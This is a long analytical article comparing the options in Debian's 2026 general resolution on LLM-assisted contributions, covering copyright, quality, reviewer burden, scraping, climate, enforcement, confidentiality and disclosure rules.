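Copyright is also a poor reason to forbid every kind of LLM assistance. It could justify a rule like GCC's, which applies from about 15 lines up and does not restrict debugging. But it gives Debian little reason to forbid a developer from asking an LLM why a package stopped building, as in case (a).

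### Quality

Geiger's second argument was that LLMs produce plausible text whether or not it is correct. His most specific examples came from packaging, where the accepted methods have changed repeatedly. He expected a model to mix practices from different periods, and its output might include an invented copyright notice or a broken watch file, which Debian's tools use to find new upstream versions. He wrote that an experienced packager could fix these errors, but a newcomer would not know how.

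He supported the general claim with three sources: a November 2023 university news article about chatbots that make things up, a press report in which OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called such errors more of a feature than a bug, and a 2025 study of how a language model works internally. None was about packaging, and models had improved a great deal by August 2026.

A more recent study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), covers 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests, or proposed code changes, per engineer. The company reached the target ten months later, when it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The rates of reverted changes and later fixes both stayed flat, although they should have risen if the generated code had been markedly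 worse.

This counts against a general claim that LLM code is unfit for serious use, but Debian differs from the company in important ways. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and He and colleagues considered it an unusually favourable place for them. Output rose mostly in repositories created since 2022 and barely in older ones, whereas many Debian packages are decades old. Flat revert rates may also hide problems, because human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment and developers can only revert mistakes that someone has found. Some earlier studies reported more technical debt (shortcuts that create work later), while a controlled experiment found no harm to maintainability.

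There is less evidence about Debian packaging itself. A participant in the February discussion who signs as Martinx said Claude Code had packaged a personal Python program in about ten minutes. He called the result a very complete starting point that still needed review. One favourable anecdote doesn't disprove Geiger's prediction that LLM-made packages would generally be unfit for upload, but it does count against it. It does less to weaken Geiger's worry about newcomers, who are the least able to do that review.

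### The burden on reviewers

Geiger feared that new contributors would send LLM output to experienced developers and exhaust them. He argued that those newcomers would not learn how packaging works, so they could not replace the developers who burned out. Spreemann argued more broadly that people who use AI save time but often leave the extra checking to others, and that this imbalance would gradually erode trust within Debian.

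The 2026 studies support this argument much better than the one about quality. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer came to handle about twice as many pull requests, and automated review soon covered more of them than human review did. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common, and 57.7% reported a moderate or significant increase. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said AI cleared up low-level issues for reviewers, but also described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews.

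Rust's experience helps explain why better code does not solve the problem. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, wrote that a polished pull request used to indicate that its author had worked hard, understood the code and might stay to do more, so reviewers could justify spending time on it to train a future colleague. LLMs made polish an unreliable sign of any of these. Much of a reviewer's work is also deciding whether a change is a good idea, which takes as long for generated code as for any other. The main Rust repository had 1,281 open pull requests at the time.

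Unlike projects that review every pull request, Debian usually lets developers upload changes to their own packages without a colleague's approval. In case (b), the developer who used the model also checked its output, so no reviewer spent extra time. The burden on reviewers is greater when a newcomer needs someone with upload rights, or when maintainers receive unsolicited patches and reports. Spreemann's argument is therefore stronger against the mass filing in case (d) than against the patch in case (b), but option 7 excludes both.

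Hertzog expected a ban to make recruitment harder. He thought LLMs would help some of the next generation learn computing and even Debian packaging. He also said some existing members would probably leave if they could not use LLMs, though he acknowledged that others might leave if Debian accepted the tools. The Rust project protects reviewers without turning away all newcomers who use LLMs, by letting people submit LLM-written code after they find someone willing to review it.

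Option 7 is hardest to defend when applied to bug reports. Catanzaro said he had reviewed well over 100 suspected AI-generated vulnerability reports in four weeks. Some were spam, but others described flaws that people would probably have missed without AI, and by June 2026 he considered most such reports quite good. He thought maintainers who refused them were making their own software worse.

Several readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that a user can generate a false report in moments, while a volunteer may need hours to dismiss it. Another argued that maintainers cannot pick the good reports out of 10,000 plausible ones. Catanzaro answered that only one GNOME project, the image editor GIMP, was receiving many reports, and that its developers were happy with them apart from the duplicates.

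The second reader favoured letting people use AI to find bugs as long as they understood the bugs and wrote the reports themselves. Spreemann's rule would have had much the same effect. Catanzaro had already considered rewriting the reports and thought it wasted time and usually made them less detailed.

Banning AI output can make it harder for a project to receive vulnerability reports. In July, GNOME (2026) announced in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* that it would stop forwarding vulnerability reports to projects that prohibit AI-generated issues, because the overwhelming majority of reports now contain AI-generated text. It would instead close each report and alert the project's maintainers, who at the time did not have permission to open it. Debian has its own security arrangements, but option 7 had no exception for vulnerability reports either.

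### Scraping and other ethical objections

Fourth, Geiger accused the companies that make LLMs of copying the web for training data without regard for licences or for robots.txt, the file in which website owners tell crawlers which pages to avoid. He compared the effect on Debian's websites to a permanent denial-of-service attack. Some of the project's infrastructure had become unreachable, and administrators had to add automated checks on visitors. He also objected to the resources that training consumes.

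Codeberg described similar problems with crawlers. Anyone can download a complete repository with a single command, but the crawlers instead request every page, including old versions of unchanged files and every filtered view of a project's issues. Each request can trigger a resource-intensive database query. Codeberg also blamed demand from LLMs for rising hardware prices. A type of drive it had bought for €700 a few years earlier now cost €3,700.

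Many opponents of a ban agreed that LLMs cause harm. Hertzog wrote that he would make LLMs disappear if he had a magic wand, yet he ranked both bans below NOTA. He doubted that Debian's statements would influence policymakers and preferred to keep the project close to technical questions. *Programming and GR 2026 002* called the current situation "disastrous" but did not treat the damage as inherent in the technology. It criticised option 1 for banning future tools that might not cause these problems.

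Lucas Nussbaum (2026) saw some hope in self-hosted, open-weight models. These would reduce Debian's dependence on commercial services, but they would not undo any scraping done to train them. A model trained only on properly licensed material would come closer to meeting Geiger's objection, but option 1 would have banned its use too.

Geiger conceded that a single session with an LLM does not overload anyone's server, but argued that it is possible only because a company behaved unethically beforehand. Whether this justifies a ban depends on whether Debian should refuse a useful tool because of how it was made, even if refusing does little to reduce the harm. One of Catanzaro's readers applied this position to an extreme case, asking whether maintainers should accept a valid bug report written by forced labour. Another dismissed the comparison as absurdly extreme.

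### A ban that relies on good faith

Geiger expected people to ask how Debian would enforce option 1. He admitted enforcement could be difficult, called the ban "a statement of intent" and said he trusted the community to follow it in good faith. He proposed no penalties and no way to investigate a suspected violation. Spreemann did not address enforcement. Pierre-Elliott Bécue wrote in option 4 that a ban seemed "counter-productive and unenforceable".

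The same objection came up when Loupe adopted its ban. One participant noted that an experienced programmer's LLM-assisted code might be identical to what they would have written alone. Loupe's maintainer replied that this problem was not new, because projects already have to assume that contributors follow the rules and own the copyright in what they submit. Another participant thought reviewers could detect LLM use by inexperienced programmers by asking them to explain the code. That may be true, but it would not help Debian with case (b), where the developer understands the patch.

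Rust's policy defends rules that nobody can completely enforce in more depth. Its stated aim is to remove "plausible deniability", so that contributors must either comply or knowingly break the rules. People who lie about using an LLM first receive a warning, and repeated violations may lead to a ban. Reviewers do not have to investigate whether someone used an LLM, and the policy warns them that writing style is not evidence. It lists second-language writers and neurodivergent people among those most likely to be falsely accused. The Rust Project also suggests wording for reviewers to use when closing a pull request that is obviously LLM-made but has no disclosure.

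The two proposed bans would have made the rule similarly clear, but they gave developers no guidance on what to do when they suspected someone had used an LLM. Codeberg said people who had done careful work were already being accused of using LLMs, while others were telling their LLMs to hide the traces. A ban without such guidance could have made these disputes more common in Debian.

Some people are also more likely than others to follow a ban in good faith. Catanzaro warned that experienced developers who read a project's policy would stop sending AI-assisted reports, while people who never read it would keep sending them. Debian's long-standing members are most likely to know about a general resolution and respect it. Geiger worried most about newcomers, who have had less time to learn Debian's rules and have less reputation to lose by breaking them.

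## The three proposals asking contributors to avoid LLMs

Ian Jackson's option 3, Tobias Frost's option 6 and Holger Levsen's option 8 asked contributors to avoid LLMs but would still have allowed them to submit LLM-written code. Jackson added rules about messages and disclosure, which Debian would have enforced through its Code of Conduct. Frost and Levsen proposed position statements with no new penalties.

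Debian's list of seconds suggests that developers did not see the three proposals as a group. Jackson and four of his nine seconders also seconded option 8, but none of them seconded option 6. Five of Frost's six seconders also seconded option 4 or 5, both of which allow AI use, and Frost himself seconded option 5.

### Why Jackson did not propose a complete ban

In a January 2026 discussion about a technical change to Debian's upload files, Jackson called generative AI an environmental disaster, an investment scam, theft from creators and a criminal conspiracy with Debian among its victims. Lucas Nussbaum replied that if Jackson wanted to ban AI-assisted contributions, he should perhaps propose an official policy. In his answer, *"AI" is fractally terrible and should be beyond our pale* (2026), Jackson was incredulous that Debian might need a policy against dealing with people who were harming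 it. He argued that even developers who did not care about the environment, workers or creators should care about Debian itself, because AI companies' crawlers were taking down Salsa and other project services.

That summer Jackson did propose a policy, option 3. Its background section begins with a complaint he hadn't made in January, that LLMs undermine the ways free software communities form. It also adds the risk to users' mental health and repeats most of his earlier complaints. He thought that ethical and safe use of the technology was "almost impossible" and that, ideally, no software Debian relies on would contain LLM output.

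He called a complete ban "currently impractical" because many upstream projects disagree and accept such code. Debian would have had to drop the Linux kernel to exclude it, as Ansgar had pointed out in February.

This explains why Jackson did not try to keep LLM-written code out of the whole distribution, but not why he asked Debian's own contributors to avoid LLMs when writing packages instead of banning their use. A ban could have exempted upstream code, as Matthias Geiger's did in option 1, which Jackson seconded.

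The voting rules may have been one reason. *Programming and GR 2026 002* pointed out that option 3 was more likely than option 1 to reach its required majority, because it would have changed the Code of Conduct rather than the Social Contract. Option 3 still failed, as 176 voters ranked it above NOTA and 230 ranked it below.

### Three requests and five rules

Jackson asked contributors to avoid LLMs in their Debian work, decision-makers within Debian to discourage LLM use as much as practical, and everyone else, especially other free software communities, to reject the technology. He expected the second request to involve "uncomfortable compromises" and knew that some people would ignore the third. Matthew Vernon, who had wanted a similar appeal in February, seconded option 8 but not option 3.

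A developer could have ignored all three requests without breaking a rule. The binding part of option 3 came after them:

- People must draft their messages to other people within Debian without any help from an LLM. This covers bug reports, mailing-list posts, discussions on Salsa and posts on Planet Debian, a site that collects contributors' blogs.
- Moderators and disciplinary teams interpret the rule on messages and may make narrow exceptions to it.
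- Contributors must disclose any use of LLMs for Debian work.
- Individual projects and maintainers may ban LLM contributions completely, and contributors must respect those bans, including bans by upstream projects.
- Violations count as violations of the relevant code of conduct and should lead to "swift and proportionate disciplinary action".

These rules are stricter about prose than about code. A developer could have uploaded a 500-line script written by an LLM, as long as they disclosed it and the maintainers had no ban, but could not have asked the LLM to draft an email announcing the script. Geiger's option 1 would have excluded the script but did not clearly cover ordinary emails.

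Jackson did not give a reason for the difference, but it fits his argument about practicality. Debian receives most of its code from upstream and can't decide how upstream programmers write it. But it runs the mailing lists and the bug tracker, so it can set rules for what people post there.

Jackson's rule on messages also went further than Gard Spreemann's option 7. Spreemann would have let someone write a bug report and then ask a model to criticise it, whereas Jackson ruled out any LLM help with drafting. But Jackson's proposal let moderators make exceptions, which option 7 did not. They could, for instance, have allowed a reporter to use an LLM to translate a message from Japanese, or accepted a valuable security report written with a model's help.

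Jackson set no minimum for disclosure, so a developer who asked a model to explain a single error message would have had to disclose it, even if the answer was useless. Jackson also did not say where the disclosure should go. A commit message is an obvious place to mention generated code, but research with a model may not lead to a commit.

Jackson wrote in option 3 that contributors "must" disclose LLM use, while Nussbaum in option 2 and Pierre-Elliott Bécue in option 4 wrote that they "should". The AI-generated comparison *Debian General Resolution* nonetheless lists disclosure as "Required" for all three.

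### Enforcing the rules through the Code of Conduct

Debian's Code of Conduct mostly concerns behaviour that other people can see, such as insults on a mailing list, which a moderator can check by reading the emails. Under option 3, a moderator would have had to find out how someone wrote an email, or whether a developer had consulted a model before fixing a package, and often could not have told this from the text.

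Jackson did not specify what evidence moderators would need. Some cases would have been easy, such as when a contributor admitted using a chatbot or left part of its reply in a bug report. In other cases, a moderator might have had only the writing style to judge by, which the Rust Project tells its reviewers not to treat as evidence. A wrongly accused contributor could hardly have proved that they wrote an email without an LLM.

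Mandatory disclosure might also have disadvantaged people who obeyed it. Some developers were already under pressure to withdraw AI-assisted work. Option 3 would have required everyone who used an LLM to say so, while Debian officially asked its decision-makers to discourage LLM use. Anyone who didn't disclose would have avoided that pressure unless a moderator found out.

The case for a penalty is that other people depend on the disclosure. A maintainer who wants to refuse LLM contributions cannot do so if contributors hide that they used an LLM. A clear duty to disclose would also have removed plausible deniability, which Rust's policy aims to do.

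Jackson's rule on other projects' bans would have extended Debian's discipline to conduct outside Debian. For example, GCC's policy already excludes a 100-line fix written with an LLM. Under option 3, a Debian maintainer who sent GCC's developers such a fix might also have faced disciplinary action in Debian for failing to respect an upstream ban.

*Programming and GR 2026 002* described option 3 as weaker than option 1 in some places and stronger in others, and said its additions to the Code of Conduct were not "particularly well phrased". Hertzog grouped it with options 1 and 7 as proposals that forbid LLM use, but option 3 forbids it only for messages, not for code.

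### Frost's advice and its limits

In option 6, Frost listed concerns about copyright, privacy, the quality and provenance of generated material, and the health of free software communities. He did not mention energy or the climate. He concluded that Debian should encourage contributors to avoid generative AI "where practical" and to prefer human authorship, collaboration and technical understanding.

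Frost left it to contributors to decide what was practical. A developer could have stopped using LLMs altogether, or decided that avoiding them was never practical for a large package, without violating the statement. Frost justified this by arguing that Debian has long relied on its contributors' judgment instead of prescribing how they work. Contributors would have remained responsible for whatever they submitted, and Debian's existing standards for quality, licensing and legal compliance would still have applied.

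Frost treated disclosure as a courtesy that would have helped people who preferred not to deal with AI-assisted content make an informed choice. Disclosed work would not have faced different technical or procedural standards. *Programming and GR 2026 002* attributed "requests and requirements" about marking LLM-assisted work to Frost, but he made only requests and wrote explicitly that disclosure was not required.

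Frost was firmer about confidentiality. He wrote that contributors using external AI services should take "particular care" not to reveal embargoed security information, credentials, private messages or personal data. This too was a recommendation, and he proposed no penalty.

### The right to refuse AI-assisted work

Frost also wrote that nothing in option 6 required anyone to use AI or prevented contributors and maintainers from refusing AI-assisted contributions. Option 3 was the only other proposal that made this freedom explicit.

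Maintainers already had much of this authority, because Debian's constitution lets developers make decisions about their own work. But option 6 would have made it explicit, so a maintainer could have cited it if a contributor argued that maintainers had no right to reject AI-assisted patches because Debian allowed them.

Jackson's version was stronger. Suppose a maintainer announces that she does not accept LLM-written patches, and a contributor sends her one without disclosing that an LLM wrote it. Under option 6, she could have rejected the patch if she found out, but he would not have broken a rule. Under option 3, he would have broken the rules on disclosure and on respecting maintainers' bans, and could have faced disciplinary action.

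Neither Jackson nor Frost explained what should happen when a package's co-maintainers disagree. Jackson allowed "individual projects and maintainers" to impose bans, which could mean the team or any of its members. Frost left such disagreements to Debian's "existing collaborative processes", so a divided team would have had to negotiate or take the dispute elsewhere in the project.

Hertzog wanted maintainers and teams to have this freedom even if Debian as a whole allowed LLM contributions. He hoped it would keep people who might otherwise leave Debian. He ranked options 2 and 4 first because he thought they answered the main question most clearly, and put option 6 in his second group and option 3 in his last. Neither option 2 nor option 4 mentions this freedom, so he suggested that Debian issue a further statement on maintainers' rights after the vote.

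### Levsen's climate argument

Levsen titled option 8 "Avoid the use of LLM: climate destruction is a deal breaker". He thought Debian could not discuss the technology separately from the companies that train and promote LLMs, their motives, and the resources they consume. He did not object to the technology itself, which he described as "just maths and enough training material".

He argued mainly that worldwide LLM use speeds up the destruction of the planet's ecosystem, and that this is reason enough to avoid LLMs. Because all of Debian's users live on Earth, he considered caring about the climate a self-evident part of working for them.

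Levsen answered the objection that other activities also harm the climate, some of them more than LLMs. He questioned how this was even an argument and said that people should reduce the damage as much and as fast as they can. If others are not doing so, he said, that is "even more reason to compensate for their irresponsible actions".

This is a good reply to the claim that other pollution excuses LLM use, since a developer's flight to a conference doesn't make a data centre's electricity use harmless. But the objection can also be about priorities. If building and testing Debian's packages used ten times as much electricity as its contributors' LLM sessions, Debian could ask why it should discourage LLMs before cutting back on some of the tests. Nussbaum had made a similar comparison with automated testing in February.

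Levsen could answer that Debian needs to build its packages but managed for decades without LLMs. That would justify giving up LLMs first if they bring only small benefits. Someone who believes LLMs help Debian fix many more bugs would want to know how much energy they use, to weigh it against that benefit. Levsen gave no figures for this energy use, either worldwide or by Debian's contributors.

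Hertzog shared Levsen's concern but did not see how a statement by Debian would help the climate. He wrote that if he were a political decision-maker, he would forbid new data centres unless their builders also provided renewable energy to cover the extra consumption. His objection to a statement is strongest if option 8 was meant to influence governments or AI companies. But Levsen also asked Debian's contributors to use LLMs less, which could have had some effect, however small, without persuading anyone outside the project.

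Another difficulty is that the environmental cost of LLMs can change. *Programming and GR 2026 002* made this point against option 1 but found option 8 closest to its own position, because Levsen condemned the environmental and moral harm without condemning the technology. He made no exception for models run on renewable electricity or on a contributor's own computer. Running a model at home would not fully meet his objection, since it still uses electricity and training the model already used energy.

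Levsen wanted to "condemn LLM (resource) usage but not LLM users". He also seconded option 4, which accepts AI-assisted work. Others who disliked LLMs had similarly mixed positions. In *A more nuanced view of LLMs* (2026), the blogger at anarc.at wrote that "LLM is bad", the gist of the blog's earlier posts, was not a balanced or useful opinion. The blogger wanted to be more honest about their own LLM use, which was not daily.

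Despite its title, option 8 was "just a position statement", according to Levsen. He said he went no further because LLM use is hard and perhaps impossible to detect, and because Debian cannot impose its policies on the projects whose software it packages. The difficulty of detection was the stronger reason, since the bans in options 1 and 7 did not apply to upstream projects either.

### What options 6 and 8 had in common

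After making the climate argument, Levsen used much of Frost's text. Four passages are identical or nearly so, apart from "LLM" in place of "generative AI" or "AI":

- the list of ethical, legal, technical and social concerns, to which Levsen added the word "also"
- the encouragement to avoid the tools "where practical" and prefer human authorship
- the passage on contributors' judgment, responsibility and existing standards
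- the paragraph near the end expressing trust in Debian's developers, maintainers and contributors

Levsen left out Frost's advice on confidential information and his protection for maintainers who refuse AI-assisted work. He also reduced the paragraphs on disclosure to a sentence saying that Debian would appreciate it. Despite its much harsher title, option 8 therefore gave opponents of LLMs less practical support than option 6. A maintainer who wanted to reject an LLM-written patch could have cited Frost's statement directly, but under Levsen's she would have had to rely on her existing powers.

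Voters preferred option 6 to option 8 by 225 to 155. The two proposals made almost the same request of contributors, so Levsen's climate argument and title probably caused much of that difference. Some voters may also have valued the clauses he left out.

### The four test contributions

| Contribution | Option 3 | Option 6 | Option 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Explained build failure | Allows it if the developer discloses the model | Allows it | Allows it |
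| (b) Undisclosed patch | Breaks the disclosure rule | Allows it, but encourages disclosure | Allows it, but would appreciate disclosure |
| (c) Drafted bug report | Breaks the rule on messages | Allows it, but maintainers may refuse it | Allows it |
| (d) Mass filing | Breaks the rule on messages | Allows it, but maintainers may refuse the reports | Allows it |

Option 3 requires disclosure in case (a) even though the package contains no LLM output. A developer who said nothing would have broken the same rule as the developer in case (b). Moderators might have treated the two developers differently because Jackson asked for proportionate penalties, but he did not distinguish between the two cases.

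Option 3 would have allowed the patch in case (b) with a line saying that a model wrote it, unless the package's maintainers had banned such work. It would not have allowed the bug report in case (c), even with disclosure, because the report was a message to other people and a model drafted it. The developer could have posted the original notes or asked a moderator for an exception.

In case (d), each of the 300 reports would have broken the rule on messages. Jackson's proposal had no separate rule about bulk changes. A developer could have used the agent to search the archive, as long as they disclosed that and wrote the reports themselves. A single report might have led to a warning, but 300 would have given moderators a much stronger reason to act.

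Options 6 and 8 would not have forbidden any of the four contributions. Both discouraged LLM use in every case, even the request for an explanation in case (a), but a contributor who thought avoiding LLMs was impractical could still have used one. Debian's existing procedure for mass bug filings would still have applied to case (d), as it does to reports generated with an ordinary script.

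## The three proposals allowing AI use, including the winner

Lucas Nussbaum's option 2, Pierre-Elliott Bécue's option 4 and Marc Haber's option 5 all allowed contributors to submit LLM-written work, provided they took responsibility for it. Nussbaum attached six conditions. Bécue wrote a shorter set of guidelines, with stricter rules about signing and uploading. Haber, whose proposal won, mostly restated standards that already applied to every contribution.

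### Nussbaum's six conditions

Nussbaum began Option 2 with doubts about the quality, maintainability and legal status of AI-assisted work, and with wider concerns about society, the IT industry, free software, the environment and scrapers. He then wrote that many contributors still find the tools helpful, and that Debian allows AI-assisted contributions, even fully generated ones, if they meet his conditions.

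The condition on tools is that the provider's terms of service should not restrict how people use, change or distribute the output in Debian. If a service forbade its customers to use generated code in competing products, a script from that service would fail the condition, because free software licences let people use a program for any purpose.

Under the licensing condition, contributors should verify their right to submit any existing material in a tool's output, but it is hard to know when the output includes any. Pogorelec (2026), in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, pointed out that when a model reproduces code from a restrictively licensed project, nothing in the output shows where it came from. A contributor who doesn't recognise the code would have little reason to check it.

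Under the accountability condition, contributors vouch for the technical merit, security, licence compliance and usefulness of what they submit. They should fully understand their changes and be ready to justify them. Because Nussbaum included usefulness, a contributor would have had to answer even for a correct patch that was pointless.

Contributors should also discuss "bulk or autonomously generated contributions" before submitting them. This is broader than Debian's existing procedure for mass bug filings, because the "or" means that even a single patch from an agent working on its own would have called for discussion first.

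The remaining conditions cover disclosure and confidential information. Nussbaum wrote that contributors "must not" send non-public or sensitive project information to untrusted AI providers. He used "must" only in this condition. In the others, he told contributors what they "should" do or stated that they were responsible for the result.

### Bécue's rules for submitters

Bécue gave option 4 a permissive title but opened the text by stating that Debian does not endorse or recommend AI assistants for software development. He mentioned ethics, legality and copyright, then argued that people were already using the tools and would continue, so he wanted to regulate what submitters do.

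Under Bécue's proposal, all AI-assisted work would have had to comply with the DFSG, as human work already must. The submitter would have been solely responsible for the work and would have had to evaluate it, understand it and be able to "explain and defend it". A contributor who could not explain why a generated patch changed a particular line would not have met this standard, even if the patch worked.

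His other rules for submitters were aimed at AI agents. People would have had to add their own OpenPGP signatures, the cryptographic signatures that show who sent a package, commit or email. They would also have had to explicitly submit anything that ends up in production, such as a package upload or a change to a project's main Git branch. An agent could have prepared a new version of a package, but its user would have had to sign and upload it. Options 2 and 5 ask only that a person oversee such automated processes.

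*Programming and GR 2026 002* called option 4 a weaker form of option 2. Its author thought option 4 still implied Nussbaum's extra requirements and did not understand why the two proposals had not merged. Some of those requirements are implied. For example, a contributor who must comply with the DFSG would also have to check whether a tool's terms restrict the output. But Bécue wrote nothing about discussing bulk changes in advance. He also specified who signs and uploads the work and explicitly excluded upstream work, neither of which Nussbaum mentioned.

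### Haber's neutral statement

Under option 5, Debian "neither endorses nor prohibits" generative AI in the development, maintenance or documentation of anything published within the project. Since Debian had no earlier ban, contributors may use the tools. Haber's wording is weaker than Nussbaum's, which says Debian "allows" AI-assisted work, but the effect on someone preparing a patch is nearly the same.

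After the vote, Haber wrote on Debian's mailing list that "it is just too early to take a final decision on the matter," as quoted in Slashdot's *Debian Decides*. He suggested returning to the question in about two years. *Programming and GR 2026 002* describes option 5 as an attempt at a middle ground that essentially refused to take a stance.

The statement does take a position on productivity. Haber wrote that generative AI can "substantially improve the productivity of contributors" who use it responsibly, giving volunteers more time for work that requires expertise, judgment, review and collaboration. No other proposal makes such a strong claim for the tools. Haber cited no evidence for it and did not mention the time other people spend checking the results, which was Gard Spreemann's main concern in option 7.

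Haber also left the environment, scraping and the health of free software communities out of option 5. Hertzog described the option as basically the status quo. He regretted that it did not acknowledge people's concerns about AI, so he ranked it below options 2, 4, 6 and 8, though still above NOTA. Voters who wanted Debian to allow LLMs but also criticise how companies build them could choose option 2, or option 4, which stated both positions more briefly.

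The rest of the statement supports Hertzog's description. It requires contributions to meet the same standards of quality, correctness, maintainability and legal compliance whatever tools people use to make them. Haber ended by saying that generative AI is neither exempt from Debian's standards nor subject to special rules beyond them, and that submitters are accountable for their contributions.

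That last paragraph could cause an argument about maintainers' rights. Unlike Ian Jackson and Tobias Frost, Haber did not say whether a maintainer may refuse all AI-assisted patches. A contributor could cite the phrase about special rules to challenge such a refusal, and the maintainer could answer that a neutral statement does not take away her authority over her packages.

### The duty to understand, review and test

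Haber expects contributors to understand, review and test AI output, and to modify it where appropriate, before adding it to Debian. Haber considers uploading it "blindly", without suitable human review, inconsistent with the project's established practices. Neither Nussbaum nor Bécue mentioned testing, but both wanted contributors to be able to justify their work to others, which Haber did not ask for. A reviewer who wants an explanation of a generated patch would have had clearer support under option 2 or 4.

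Option 5 depends heavily on this duty because it adds no other check on quality. Pogorelec cited an analysis by the security company OX Security of more than 300 software repositories, 50 of which used AI coding tools. Line for line, the generated code was no worse than human code. The problem was its volume, because when more code arrived, reading, running and discussing it were the first steps people skipped.

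Debian's volunteers have no managers setting output targets, so they may feel less pressure to skip these steps. But if a developer reads a generated patch carelessly and uploads it without a colleague's approval, users may be the first to notice a mistake.

### The copyright question left open

Haber acknowledged that many countries have not settled the legal status of AI-generated material, and listed open questions about copyright, authorship, licensing and the reproduction of training data. Debian does not try to answer them in option 5, and takes no position on whether AI output is copyrightable or derives from copyrighted works.

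Contributors must still judge individual files. Haber expects them to consider each file's origin and licence, and to avoid content "whose legal status they cannot reasonably justify". Debian's existing licensing rules continue to apply, so, as Pogorelec noted, Debian requires a licence for everything in its archive but has declined to say how that requirement applies to model output.

If a developer generates a 40-line build script with an LLM and has to record its copyright and licence, she can check the tool's terms and search for distinctive lines that might come from another project. But she cannot know whether she owns the copyright, whether anyone does, or whether a court would consider the script derived from the training data.

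If she had to resolve all of those questions, option 5 would exclude most generated code, which can hardly be the intent of a neutral statement. "Reasonably" more likely refers to the checks a careful person can make. Two careful people could still disagree about whether the script belongs in Debian, and option 5 gives them no way to decide.

Nussbaum's licensing condition is easier to follow because it concerns only existing material in the output, but it would have left the ownership of new material just as uncertain. Bécue's requirement to comply with the DFSG is stricter than the other two, at least as written, but he did not explain how a contributor could show that generated code complies.

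### Confidential information and bulk changes

All three proposals restrict the use of AI with private project information, such as reports about security bugs that developers have agreed to keep secret until a fix is ready. They draw the line in different places:

- Nussbaum ruled out tools that send the information to untrusted providers.
- Bécue ruled out all cloud-based AI for sensitive or non-public data, including discussions on Debian's private mailing list.
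- Haber's statement covers third-party AI services, unless someone has explicitly authorised the disclosure and it meets Debian's security and privacy requirements.

A developer could use a model on her own computer under any of these rules, but they differ on models that a trusted organisation runs for her. In February Nussbaum mentioned open-weight models hosted by "Free Software-friendly organizations", and option 2 would have allowed her to use one if she trusted the host. Option 4 would probably have forbidden it, since the host would still be a cloud service. Under option 5 she needs authorisation, but Haber did not specify who can give it.

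Pogorelec listed confidentiality among option 5's provisions with real force and described pasting embargoed details into a hosted assistant as "explicitly out of bounds". The option's wording is somewhat softer. Haber wrote that contributors "should ensure" that they do not disclose such information, while Nussbaum wrote "must not" and Bécue wrote that nobody "shall" use a cloud service for it. A developer would have trouble defending the leak of an embargoed report under any of the three texts.

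Pogorelec also cited the security company GitGuardian, which found 28.65 million new passwords, keys and similar secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025. This shows that programmers often handle secrets carelessly, but, as Pogorelec acknowledged, the figure does not measure how often they send private material to AI services.

Haber asks contributors to seek "prior discussion and consensus" for actions that affect many packages or people, such as mass bug filings, while Nussbaum asks them only to discuss their intention. Haber's provision applies to any large-scale action, with or without AI, but not to a single patch that an agent produced alone.

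### Where the winning text came from

Two days after voting closed, Joey Hess, posting as joeyh (2026), wrote that an LLM had largely generated the text of option 5. He linked to a message sent to Debian's voting list in July, before the vote. Hess had become a Debian developer thirty years earlier and left after about eighteen years, as he recalled on joeyh.name. Debian's vote page has no note about how Haber wrote option 5, so this remains Hess's claim.

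The wording of option 5 is weak evidence of whether AI helped write it. The sentence on disclosure contains two spelling mistakes, "enourage" and "assitance", which a person probably made. But Haber reused wording from Nussbaum, who had improved his February draft with AI tools, so option 5 could contain some AI-written phrases.

The main ideas predated July, since Haber had already supported them in the February discussion. He may have used an LLM to help turn them into a formal statement.

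If Hess is right, the rival proposals would have treated the text very differently. It was sent to other developers on a mailing list, so Jackson's option 3 would have required a person to draft it without an LLM, and Spreemann's option 7 would have excluded it as AI output. Haber would have been expected to disclose the tool under option 2, but not under option 5.

### Three disclosure clauses

| | Option 2 | Option 4 | Option 5 |
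|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Contributors "should disclose" | Work "should be marked" | Debian encourages disclosure but does "not require" it |
| When it applies | A tool generated or substantially assisted a significant portion | A generative AI tool assisted the work | A contributor used AI assistance |
| Small uses | Below the threshold | The submitter decides, and marks the work if in doubt | No separate rule |
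| Where to disclose | Anywhere clearly visible to the intended audience | A suitable place, such as a commit message or changelog | Not specified |

Bécue's clause covers more work than Nussbaum's. If a developer writes 570 lines of a program and an LLM writes 30 routine ones, Bécue would have expected a note disclosing this, but Nussbaum probably would not, because the LLM's share is small. Bécue made an allowance for "lightweight" tools such as tab-completion in the coding assistant Copilot, which suggests how to finish a line. Contributors may not realise that these suggestions come from generative AI, so he trusted them to judge when the rule applied.

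Journalists read these clauses the same way as Nussbaum's comparison page, *Debian General Resolution*, which labels them "Required". Open Source For You described the permissive end of the ballot as including "mandatory disclosure", and Linuxiac reported that Nussbaum's proposal would require contributors to disclose significant assistance.

There is a good argument that option 2 requires disclosure. Nussbaum allowed AI-assisted contributions "provided the following conditions are met", and disclosure is one of those conditions, so a contribution made with an undisclosed tool is not allowed. In option 4, Bécue called the marking clause a "rule" and told contributors to add a mark when they were unsure, so marking is more than a suggestion.

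But elsewhere in their proposals, Nussbaum wrote "must not" about confidential information, and Bécue wrote that work "must" comply with the DFSG. They may therefore have chosen "should" to leave room for exceptions. Neither set a penalty for failing to disclose.

The difference would have mattered if a maintainer found that a colleague had uploaded an unlabelled generated patch. If disclosure was a strict condition, she could have argued that Debian did not allow the patch and asked him to withdraw it. If it was a recommendation, she could only have asked him to label his work next time. Haber's wording avoids this dispute, because "do not require" can't reasonably mean that disclosure is compulsory.

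### Should disclosure be compulsory?

One reason to require disclosure is that Debian may need to find AI-generated work later. A court might rule that a model's output infringes copyright, or a security researcher might discover that a model often introduces a particular flaw. If developers had named their tools in commit messages, Debian could search for the affected changes. Otherwise, it would have to ask contributors what they remembered or examine the code itself. This argument applies especially to option 5, which leaves the copyright question open.

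Disclosure can also help people decide how closely to review a contribution. Pogorelec gave the examples of a sponsor, who uploads a package for someone without upload rights, and a security team member checking a patch for a stable release. Both see only the changed lines. If they knew a model had written those lines, they could ask the contributor to explain them or look for invented functions and copyright notices.

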